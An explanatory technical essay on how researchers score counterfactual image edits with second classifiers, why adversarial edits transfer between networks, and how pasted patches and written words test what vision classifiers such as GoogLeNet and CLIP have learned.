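Researchers who use edited images to explain a classifier's decisions often check the edits with a second classifier, because human judges are slow and cost money. They want to know whether an edit that changed the first classifier's answer also changed what the picture shows.

### Counterfactual edits and the flip rate

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what a counterfactual edit can explain with the example of a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions benign or malignant. A heatmap can show that the classifier relies on the area around the lesion, but not which changes would make it label a benign lesion malignant. A counterfactual edit might give the lesion a jagged border. It might also add a surgeon's pen marks to the skin, which would reveal that the classifier relies on something irrelevant to the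 diagnosis.

The usual score for such edits is the flip rate:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of images the researcher tried to edit, and $N_{\text{flipped}}$ is the number that the target classifier then assigned the intended label. Some papers call this score target accuracy or target-class validity. It is the same measure as the targeted success rate of an adversarial attack, so faint noise that produces the intended label counts as much as a redrawn lesion that does.

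Researchers also require the edit to be small, but this makes the problem worse, because adversarial edits are usually smaller than edits that change the content. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows two edits meant to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9. Only one result looks like a 9. The other still looks like a 7, yet it scores about ten times better on a common measure of distance (the $\ell_1$ size of the change plus its $\ell_2$ size).

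Making a method less adversarial can lower its flip rate. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) guided a diffusion model with the gradients of a ResNet-50. They then added a filter that ignores the classifier's gradient wherever it differs in direction from the diffusion model's own direction toward the target class. On ImageNet, the filter improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%, so choosing by flip rate would favor the version without the filter.

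### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two scores that use additional classifiers. They assumed that tiny adversarial edits are specific to the model they were made for, so the edits usually shouldn't change another model's answer.

Their oracle score requires one additional classifier, $o$. Let $V$ be the set of edits that changed the target classifier's label. The score, as they report it, is the share of these edits on which the two classifiers agree:

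$$\text{Oracle score} = \frac{\#\{i \in V : o(x_i') = f(x_i')\}}{\#V}$$

The name is unfortunate, because this oracle is another fallible program and not the human viewers who determine the true label.

The Label Variation Score (LVS) is for collections in which each image has several labels, such as "make-up", "lipstick" and "smiling" for a face. The researcher trains a separate classifier $o_l$ for each label $l$ and measures how far its output moves:

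$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\text{JS}}\big(o_l(x_i),\, o_l(x_i')\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $d_{\text{JS}}$ compares two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$d_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The LVS is zero if the probabilities stay the same. An edit that adds make-up should have a high LVS for "make-up", perhaps a fairly high one for "lipstick", and a low one for "smiling". The score shows how much each probability changed but not in which direction, so the researcher still has to check that the edit added make-up rather than removed it.

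Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods:

- GB changes the pixels by gradient descent until the classifier gives the wanted label, with a penalty on the size of the change.
- GL also follows gradients, but uses an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) to pull the result towards typical members of the wanted class.
- GEN, their own method, uses an invertible network, which can both classify an image and run backwards to generate one. It alters the network's internal representation of the image and turns the result back into a picture.

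The LVS worked well on an artificial dataset called FakeMNIST, where a few coloured pixels in the top left corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant. GEN scored high on the label and zero on the digit. GB and GL scored lower on the label and high on the digit, which means they had altered parts of the picture unrelated to the class.

The methods had to add or remove make-up on faces from the CelebA-HQ collection. The oracle score covers only edits that changed the target classifier's label, so the last column of the table is the product of the other two.

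| Method | Flip rate | Second classifier agrees, among flipped edits | Both, among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | 96.1% | 82.8% | 79.6% |
| GL | 81.1% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| GEN | 99.3% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

GL is 15 points behind GB on flip rate, but 53 points behind when the second classifier is used to check the edits. The classifiers have only two possible answers, and the second gave the opposite answer to the target classifier on two-thirds of GL's flips. This is strong evidence that few of those flips would count as a change of make-up to anyone else.

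The result for GB is less reassuring because the second classifier agreed with 83% of its edits, only seven percentage points fewer than for GEN, even though Hvilshøj and colleagues describe GB's edits as tiny and adversarial-like. They acknowledge that an attack on one classifier may also work on the other and so get a misleadingly good score.

Another problem with the comparison is that GB and GL explained an ordinary CNN, while GEN explained the invertible network it uses to make its edits. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that the results may reflect differences between the models rather than the methods. GB's edits may have transferred more easily because the second classifier had the same design as the CNN, with new random starting weights. The invertible network might also need more visible edits before its label changes, whichever method makes them. Separating these effects would require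 a test in which all the methods explain the same model.

### The same edits with a different score

Hvilshøj and colleagues also scored one set of MNIST edits twice, once with pixel values rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 and once with them rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained new scoring models for each scale.

| Method | Agreement, −0.5 to 0.5 | Agreement, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GB | 73.4% | 48.3% |
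| GL | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| GEN | 93.1% | 91.9% |

GB's agreement fell by 25 points although the pictures were identical. The published confidence intervals are less than one point either way because they reflect only the choice of test images, not the choice of second classifier. Retraining also changes a network in random ways, so the pixel scale may not explain the whole drop. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. In a separate test with ten second classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the differences between methods remained statistically significant. The score therefore seems better suited to ranking methods than to estimating how many edits are genuine. Percentages from papers that use different second classifiers are not comparable.

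Another error can occur when the second classifier mislabels the original image, for example by labeling a bare face as having make-up. If an edit then changes the target classifier's label to make-up, the two classifiers agree even if the edit had no effect on the second one. This is easy to prevent by also running the second classifier on the original image and counting only edits that change its label.

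### A committee of classifiers

Any single second classifier may be wrong, so Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (spelled Vaeth and Fruehwald on *GradCheck*) checked their edits with several in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). They used a guided diffusion model to edit 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes, for example from "cheetah" to "leopard" or from "mashed potato" to "carbonara".

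The oracle score counts any agreement between the two classifiers, so if it covers all attempts, a cheetah image that both classifiers still label a cheetah after the edit counts as a success. Väth and colleagues instead prefer what they call oracle target accuracy, the share of all edited images that the second classifier assigns to the wanted class.

Each row below covers edits made to change one classifier's answer. The percentages show how many of the edited images that classifier and each of the others put in the wanted class. Swin is a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of the image with one another instead of relying on sliding filters.

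| Edits made against | That classifier | Robust ResNet-50 | AlexNet | UNet | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | – | 72% | 76% | 69% | 66% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32% | – | 43% | 38% | 39% |
| UNet | 99% | 36% | 48% | – | 57% | 53% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28% | 36% | 40% | – | 54% |
| Swin | 90% | 30% | 41% | 45% | 64% | – |

The robust ResNet-50 has the lowest flip rate and by far the highest acceptance by other classifiers. For most other combinations, acceptance is below 50%, and Väth and colleagues conclude that the process mainly produced adversarial edits in those cases.

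The table also shows how much the verdict depends on the judge. Swin accepted 54% of the edits made against ConvNeXt, and the robust ResNet-50 accepted 28% of the same pictures. Part of the difference comes from ordinary errors. The robust network labels only 57.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 87.3% for Swin, so it will also reject many edits that really show a leopard. AlexNet's accuracy is 63.3%, which makes its 72% acceptance of the edits in the top row more impressive than it looks. (The comparison is rough, since the accuracy covers all thousand classes and the edits only a few.)

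The robust network was not an independent check either, because its gradient was used to make all of these edits. The method follows the robust network's gradient if it is within 30 degrees of the target classifier's, and otherwise uses the closest direction to it that is within that limit. When Väth and colleagues made edits without the robust network, ConvNeXt still accepted 83% of the edits made against it, but Swin's acceptance of them fell to 20% and the robust network's to 1%.

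They also tried to explain a network with random, untrained weights, which has learned nothing to explain. The random network never assigned the wanted class to the edited images, but the committee members did for 14% to 23% of them. Without the robust network's help, this fell to between 0% and 4%. So a second classifier can accept an edit because of something in the editing method unrelated to the target classifier.

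Väth and colleagues argue that low acceptance should not count against the method that made the edits. If ConvNeXt changes its answer because of details that no other classifier uses to recognize a leopard, an accurate explanation has to show those details. On this view, low acceptance by the committee is a reason to trust the target classifier less. This is reasonable if the edit shows people what the classifier relies on, but a faint pattern that nobody can interpret explains little.

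### A copy of the target classifier as the judge

An independent second classifier may reject an edit that exposes a real flaw in the first. For example, a classifier that doesn't associate watermarks with smiling would keep its answer after the watermark edit that Delzer and Bender showed, so the edit would count as a failure.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use a different kind of second classifier, which probably avoids this. They train a new network to imitate the target classifier's answers, a process known as distillation, starting from different random weights. The copy is likely to pick up a reliance on watermarks but less likely to share accidents of the original's weights. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of flipped edits that also cross the copy's decision boundary:

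$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped\_true}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

The "true" in this formula only means that the copy's answer changed too. It has nothing to do with the true label.

The paper that proposes SCE compares it with ACE, DiME and a faster version of DiME. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise smiles, with and without a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles in the training pictures.

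| Method | Flip rate, no tag | NA, no tag | Flip rate, with tag | NA, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

The flip rate and the non-adversarial rate (the share of flips that also work on the copy) can each mislead when reported alone. With the tag, DiME flipped the classifier's answer on 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those flips, or 11% of all attempts, worked on the copy. On the ordinary faces, SCE had a higher non-adversarial rate than DiME or FastDiME, but it failed to flip so many images that it ranks last, at 75%, when the two rates are multiplied.

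SCE has an advantage in this test because it searches for edits using the gradients of one distilled copy of the target classifier, and the judge is another. Edits that work on one copy seem especially likely to work on another, whether or not people can see them. This makes SCE's 100% less convincing, though it does not explain why the other methods did so badly with the tag.

### Why edits transfer

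*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported in 2013 that some adversarial edits made for one network also fool networks with a different design or different training images. This weakens the case for a second classifier, which depends on such edits being specific to one model.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation. They call any number computed from an image a feature, and define two properties for a task with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature $\phi$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

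$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\phi(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst edit $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,\phi(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this stricter condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny edit can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns non-robust features along with shapes and colours that people recognise. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and an edit that reverses these will fool both networks.

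To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong class for it, such as "cat".
2. Add a small adversarial edit that makes an ordinary classifier answer "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label the edited image "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network only on these images, then test it on unedited images with their correct labels.

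When the wrong classes were random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong class. A network that learned from the visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network still reached 43.7%, so the faint patterns in the edits must carry information about the classes.

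Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from it, the more often edits made against the ResNet-50 transferred to an ordinary network of that design. This pattern fits the explanation, though five designs is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that the explanation covers every adversarial edit. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed edits that don't transfer and that a new network can't learn to classify from.

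A second classifier with the same design and training photographs as the target classifier is likely to share many of its non-robust features, and retraining with new random weights does little to change that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images. A second classifier built on such a network might therefore share fewer weaknesses with an ordinary target classifier. But their result is about which features help a network learn, so someone would still have to measure how often edits that change the target's answer also change the second classifier's.

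### Current transfer rates

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests over a hundred attacks under common settings. The table shows how often edits made on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, caused wrong answers from four networks. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
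| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign step, much like PGD. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps and the search depends less on peculiarities of the network at any one point. All three attacks look almost equally good on the ResNet-50, but on Inception v3 the strongest succeeds more than four times as often as the weakest.

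Other recent figures vary just as widely. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), a simple attack on several networks at once fooled other CNNs 27.6% of the time on average and vision transformers 20.3% of the time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports rates for medical images of between 75.5% and 79.0% for CNNs and above 91% for vision transformers.

Originals that a network already mislabels can inflate these success rates. *Season* (2026) uses 5,000 images that the ResNet-50 under attack labels correctly. Its transfer success rate is the share of edited images that fool another network, which may have mislabelled some of the originals. Wang and colleagues' formula also counts every wrong answer. In their tests, an adversarially trained network mislabelled 39.7% of images under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, which suggests that most of these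 errors would have occurred without any edit. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by using only images that all the networks in their test label correctly.

### Two readings of one result

When a second classifier also changes its answer after an edit, attack researchers take this as a sign of a stronger attack. They assume the edit didn't change the true label, so both classifiers must be wrong. Researchers who make counterfactual edits take the same result as a sign that the picture really changed, so both classifiers must be right.

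In a task with two classes, the two fields compute the same number if the second classifier labelled the originals correctly. GL's 33% agreement on make-up would be called a 33% transfer rate in an attack paper. A higher number could be evidence of real make-up or of a more dangerous attack, depending on what people see in the pictures, which neither classifier can determine.

A second classifier is harder to fool into giving the wanted class when it has more classes to choose from. An untargeted attack transfers if the second classifier gives any wrong answer, but a counterfactual edit has to make it give the wanted class. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of transfer, known as targeted transfer, an open problem. An adversarial edit from "cheetah" to "leopard" is therefore less likely to pass the check on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, than one from "no make-up" to "make-up", where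 any change of answer produces the wanted one.

### From agreement to a share of genuine edits

A researcher who knows how often the second classifier makes each kind of mistake can correct for it. Call an edit genuine if people give the edited image the wanted class. Among edits that changed the target classifier's label, let $q$ be the share that are genuine, and assume for now that the rest are adversarial. Let $s$ be the share of genuine edits that the second classifier accepts, and $t$ the share of adversarial edits that it accepts ($t$ is a rate here, not a target class). The overall agreement $A$ is then

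$$A = q s + (1 - q)\,t$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{A - t}{s - t}$$

Suppose the second classifier accepts 95% of genuine edits and 30% of adversarial ones, and agrees with the target classifier on 69% of all flipped edits (these numbers are invented). Then

$$q = \frac{0.69 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} = 0.60$$

So 60% of the edits are genuine, although the second classifier accepts 69%. The probability that an edit is genuine is $0.57/0.69$, or about 83%, if the second classifier accepts it, and about 10% if the classifier rejects it.

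The estimate is sensitive to $t$. With the same agreement of 69%, a $t$ of 0.10 would imply that 69% of the edits are genuine, and a $t$ of 0.50 would imply 42%. The check becomes less informative as $s$ and $t$ get closer, and sampling error also grows because the formula divides it by $s - t$. With 200 edits, the estimate of 60% has a margin of about ten points either way, even if $s$ and $t$ are known exactly.

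The MNIST experiment shows why $s$ and $t$ can't be taken from another study. If both second classifiers had the invented rates above, the estimated share of genuine edits among GB's would be 67% with one classifier and 28% with the other. Both estimates are for the same edits, so $s$, $t$ or both must have differed between the classifiers. The value of $t$ also depends on the editing method, as the range from 7.5% to 46.3% for attacks on the same ViT suggests.

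A second classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If two classifiers with the same error rates err independently, an edit that both accept has about a 94% chance of being genuine. If they always accept the same edits, the chance remains 83%. For classifiers that share training data and non-robust features, it will be between these two figures.

Measuring $s$ and $t$ requires people to label a sample:

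1. Draw a random sample of edits that changed the target classifier's label.
2. Ask people to name what each edited image shows, without telling them either classifier's answer.
3. Run the second classifier on the images to which people gave the wanted class. The share it accepts is $s$.
4. Run it on the images to which people gave the original class. The share it accepts is $t$.

Images that people put in neither class need an acceptance rate of their own and another term in the formula.

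People's answers already give the share of genuine edits in the sample, so the second classifier adds little there. It saves work when the researcher makes thousands more edits with the same method, against the same target classifier and on similar images, because $s$ and $t$ should then stay roughly the same. If the method, the target classifier or the kind of image changes, people have to label a new sample.

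## Using label changes to test what a network has learned

Researchers also edit images and compare the labels to study how a network reaches its answers. Because they are studying the classifier itself, a label change is direct evidence about it, even if the true label stays the same. Working out which part of the edit caused the change is difficult.

A typical test has four steps:

1. An interpretation tool, which summarises what happens inside the network, suggests that some feature pushes it towards a certain class.
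2. The researcher predicts which label the network will give if that feature appears in a picture of something else.
3. The researcher pastes the feature into such a picture, usually as a small photograph.
4. The researcher runs the classifier and compares the new label with the prediction.

Researchers call this a copy-and-paste edit. People can see and name what was added, unlike the faint grain that PGD produces. If nobody has optimised the patch against the classifier, the predicted label change could also easily not happen, so observing it is more informative.

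### A baseball beside a whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied GoogLeNet, the network from the panda example. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through it and recorded one layer's activations (its internal values) at a random position in each. They used software to arrange these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell, and generated a picture of the kind of image that produces each average. They also estimated which classes each cell supports.

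One cell that supports "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the top class to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

The label "great white shark" is better evidence for the interpretation than "baseball". The picture contains a baseball, so "baseball" is an acceptable answer. But it contains no shark, and a patch that merely confused the network could have led to hundreds of other classes.

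Pasting noodles beside a frying pan did less to move the classifier's answer towards "wok". Carter and colleagues point out that the noodle cells differed less in how strongly they supported the two classes. They suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the label to the predicted class on about two images in five. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patch wasn't working just by covering up the original object. They caution that many comparisons between classes suggest no such patch, that they tested only one network, and that patches optimised against a network work far more reliably.

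### Edits based on descriptions of neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. (A neuron here is one filter, applied across the whole image.) They marked the places where each neuron was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "water" or "blue". Their score for how well concept $C$ describes neuron $n$ is the overlap

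$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\#\{\text{places where } n \text{ is active and } C \text{ is present}\}}{\#\{\text{places where } n \text{ is active or } C \text{ is present}\}}$$

A search then combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT to increase the overlap. One neuron's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the longer descriptions match the neurons' activity only loosely.

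These neurons feed directly into the layer that computes the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how the neuron affects that class's score. One neuron responds to water that isn't blue and raises the score for "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, the label changed from "swimming hole" to "grotto". The neuron's description implies that the score for "swimming hole" will fall, but not that "grotto" will replace it. Another neuron responds to ice and igloos and raises the score for "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room", as predicted.

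They also tried the edits on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The blue water often worked there too, which suggests a bias in the shared training data. The igloo did not work consistently, which suggests a quirk of the ResNet-18. A failure on the other networks would lower the score of an attack or a counterfactual edit, but in this test it helps locate the cause.

In tests that varied the size and position of the patches, very small ones usually left the label unchanged. Larger igloo patches worked quite reliably, but a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable.

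The cradle example also shows how a correct prediction can rest on a misleading description. Mu and Andreas found a neuron described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they think detects vertical rails. Their list of concepts did not include rails, so their search could not produce that description. If the same neuron causes the cradle's effect, a picture of railings should also work. Mu and Andreas warn against treating descriptions of neurons as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

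A fixed list of concepts is unnecessary in the method of Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their software, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions $E$ marked, and looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term favours descriptions people would give to those regions, and the second penalises descriptions they would give to almost any neuron. Some of the resulting descriptions combine unrelated things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". Hernandez and colleagues repeated Mu and Andreas's robustness experiments with neurons of this kind and reached similar conclusions.

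### Feature-level patches

A researcher can also optimise a patch first and then ask what it shows. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this with an image generator, BigGAN. They adjusted the generator's internal values instead of individual pixels, which makes the patches more likely to contain shapes that people can describe. The patch covers a sixteenth of the photograph, and the optimiser looks for the adjustment $\delta$ that minimises

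$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[L\big(C(A(x, \delta, t, l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\right]$$

Here $A$ inserts the patch into photograph $x$ at location $l$ with transformation $t$, and $C$ is the target classifier, a ResNet-50. Because the optimiser averages over random photographs, locations and transformations, the patch can't depend on the details of one picture. $L_{\text{reg}}$ favours patches that are smooth, realistic and look like something other than the target class. Without that last preference, a patch meant to turn "bee" into "fly" could show a fly.

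The optimised patch for bees and flies contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" with a probability of 55% to "fly" with 97%. The photograph tests the interpretation better than the generated patch does, because the optimiser could have added anything to the patch that raised the score but never altered the photograph.

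The baseline patches were real pictures of the target class. With these patches, the classifier gave the target class an average probability of only 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even split among a thousand classes. A small inserted picture therefore usually has little effect, even when it shows the target class. But this baseline is an average over many classes, so it doesn't show how easily a picture of a bee can be pushed towards "fly".

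Similar classes are easier to confuse, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that copy-and-paste edits tend to be much easier when the original and target classes are related. It counts only nine successful examples on ImageNet networks in earlier work, three from each of three papers.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper and others, 2022) later automated the search for natural patches. Its method, SNAFUE, uses embeddings (a network's internal values for a picture) to find natural images that cause a chosen wrong label when pasted into another image. It found ten suitable patches for each of the nine known examples without human involvement.

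### Written words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from images paired with text. It encodes images and text separately, and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a version whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. Some of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words associated with it. OpenAI describes one that responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog made the model label the picture "piggy bank".

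To measure how often such edits work, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their classifier, a simple one trained on the encoder's output, labelled 74.2% of the unedited images correctly. An image that already had the chosen class before the edit did not count as a success. The table gives four results from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

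| Text | Chosen class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Each text covers about the same share of the image but leads to a different class, so hiding part of the object can't explain the results. "Meow" is especially informative because it isn't part of the class name. A test with neutral words would show how often any text has the same effect.

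Goh and colleagues also put handwritten labels on household objects, and their pictures include an apple with a blank label, which is a good control because it covers the fruit without adding a word. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a whole dataset, which *SCAM* (2025) first described. The dataset contains photographs with a handwritten word, versions with the word removed, and versions with the word added digitally. The digital words had much the same effect as the handwritten ones, which supports using digital edits in tests like Goh and colleagues'.

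Another way to test the explanation is to change the network instead of the image. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, writing the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. They wrote a random class name on every test image. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as responding to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting neurons chosen from the whole network by the same ranking method, but without using the descriptions, raised it by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped find neurons that caused some of the errors, though most of the loss in accuracy remained.

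More recent work applies both approaches to CLIP. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) presents a way to reduce the effect of written words without retraining the model, and reports an improvement of up to 19.6% on a version of ImageNet-100 with added text. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt) describes neurons in words and uses the descriptions to generate adversarial images automatically. It uses a version of CLIP with a vision transformer, so the approach is not limited to CNNs.

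### What else a patch changes

A pasted baseball adds stitching to the picture, but it may also cover the whale's head. The label could then change because the network has less evidence of a whale. The sharp edge of the patch may also activate some neurons. A baseball floating in the sea is unlike anything in the training photographs, and the network's answers to such pictures may be erratic.

Even if the object is responsible, the researcher may have misunderstood why. A traffic light has coloured circles, but it also has a dark casing and a long rectangular shape. To test these features separately, the researcher could paste in the coloured circles without the casing, and then the casing without the circles.

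Some pictures' labels are also easier to change than others. The bee started at only 55%. Goh and colleagues illustrate their test with a picture labelled "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, just ahead of "miniature pinscher" at 14.3%. Writing "pizza" on it eight times raised "pizza" to 83.7%. Both edits clearly had a large effect, but a much weaker one might also have changed these labels. Reporting the probabilities before and after the edit is therefore useful, and can also reveal an effect when the label stays the same.

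### Comparing with control patches

Control edits show how often the label would change without the predicted feature. Each should have the same size and position as the patch under test:

- A patch of random noise hides the same part of the picture and adds an outline, but shows no object.
- A photograph of an unrelated object also tests whether any recognisable object would be enough.

The researcher should use several unrelated objects, because any one of them might happen to affect the network for reasons specific to that object. The test also needs many backgrounds, because an effect on one whale photograph could depend on the colour of the water or the angle of the whale.

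Suppose a researcher pastes a baseball into 200 photographs of grey whales, and pastes a randomly chosen, unrelated object into a copy of each. The results below are invented.

| Patch | Label changes | Label becomes "great white shark" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 60% | 50% |
| Unrelated object | 25% | 2% |
| Difference | 35 points | 48 points |

The baseball patch changed the label on 60% of the photographs and a patch of an unrelated object changed it on 25%, so the estimated effect of the baseball itself is 35 percentage points. The margin of error is seven to twelve points either way, depending on how often both patches change the label of the same photograph.

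The last column is a stricter test of the prediction because an unrelated object sometimes changes the label but rarely changes it to "great white shark." The difference between the baseball and an unrelated object is larger here than in the first column because, on some photographs where either would change the label, only the baseball changes it to "great white shark."

A label change of any kind is 2.4 times as likely with the baseball as with an unrelated object (60% against 25%), so one such change is weak evidence. A change to "great white shark" is 25 times as likely with the baseball, which makes it much stronger evidence. A researcher with only a few pictures therefore gains a lot by naming the expected class before running the classifier.

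### Choosing the best of many tries

Carter and colleagues' success rate rose from about 40% to about 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each image. Extra tries can also raise the success rate of an irrelevant patch. If such a patch had a 5% chance of producing the predicted label in each corner, and the four results were independent, it would succeed in at least one corner on 18.5% of images. The real results are probably correlated, which would make the increase smaller. A fair comparison gives the control patches the same choice of corners and sizes.

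Selecting among patches has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 50 patches on 100 photographs each, and every patch has a true label-change rate of 25%. By chance, the best of the 50 will typically change the label in about 35% of its photographs. If the researcher reports only that patch, it will appear to have an effect of ten percentage points over the control rate of 25%. On new photographs, its rate should return to about 25%.

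Hernandez and colleagues measured how much one such choice affected their own result. The gain was 4.9 points when they used images with misleading text to decide how many neurons to delete, and 3.1 points when they decided without those images.

How much selection matters depends on the claim. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking at what individual neurons respond to, but they found "shark" by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked. Someone who wants to fool the classifier needs only one effective word, however many others failed. But a search that keeps only effective words can't show how well anyone understands the network. The same applies to patches from an automated search such as SNAFUE.

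To test an interpretation tool, a researcher needs to know how often its predictions are correct. Mu and Andreas show individual examples, which show that some predictions are correct but not how often. In a stronger test, the researcher would use one set of photographs to choose the patch, its size and position, and the expected label, and would record these choices. The researcher would then run the test once on new photographs, with control patches, and count every prediction, including those that failed.
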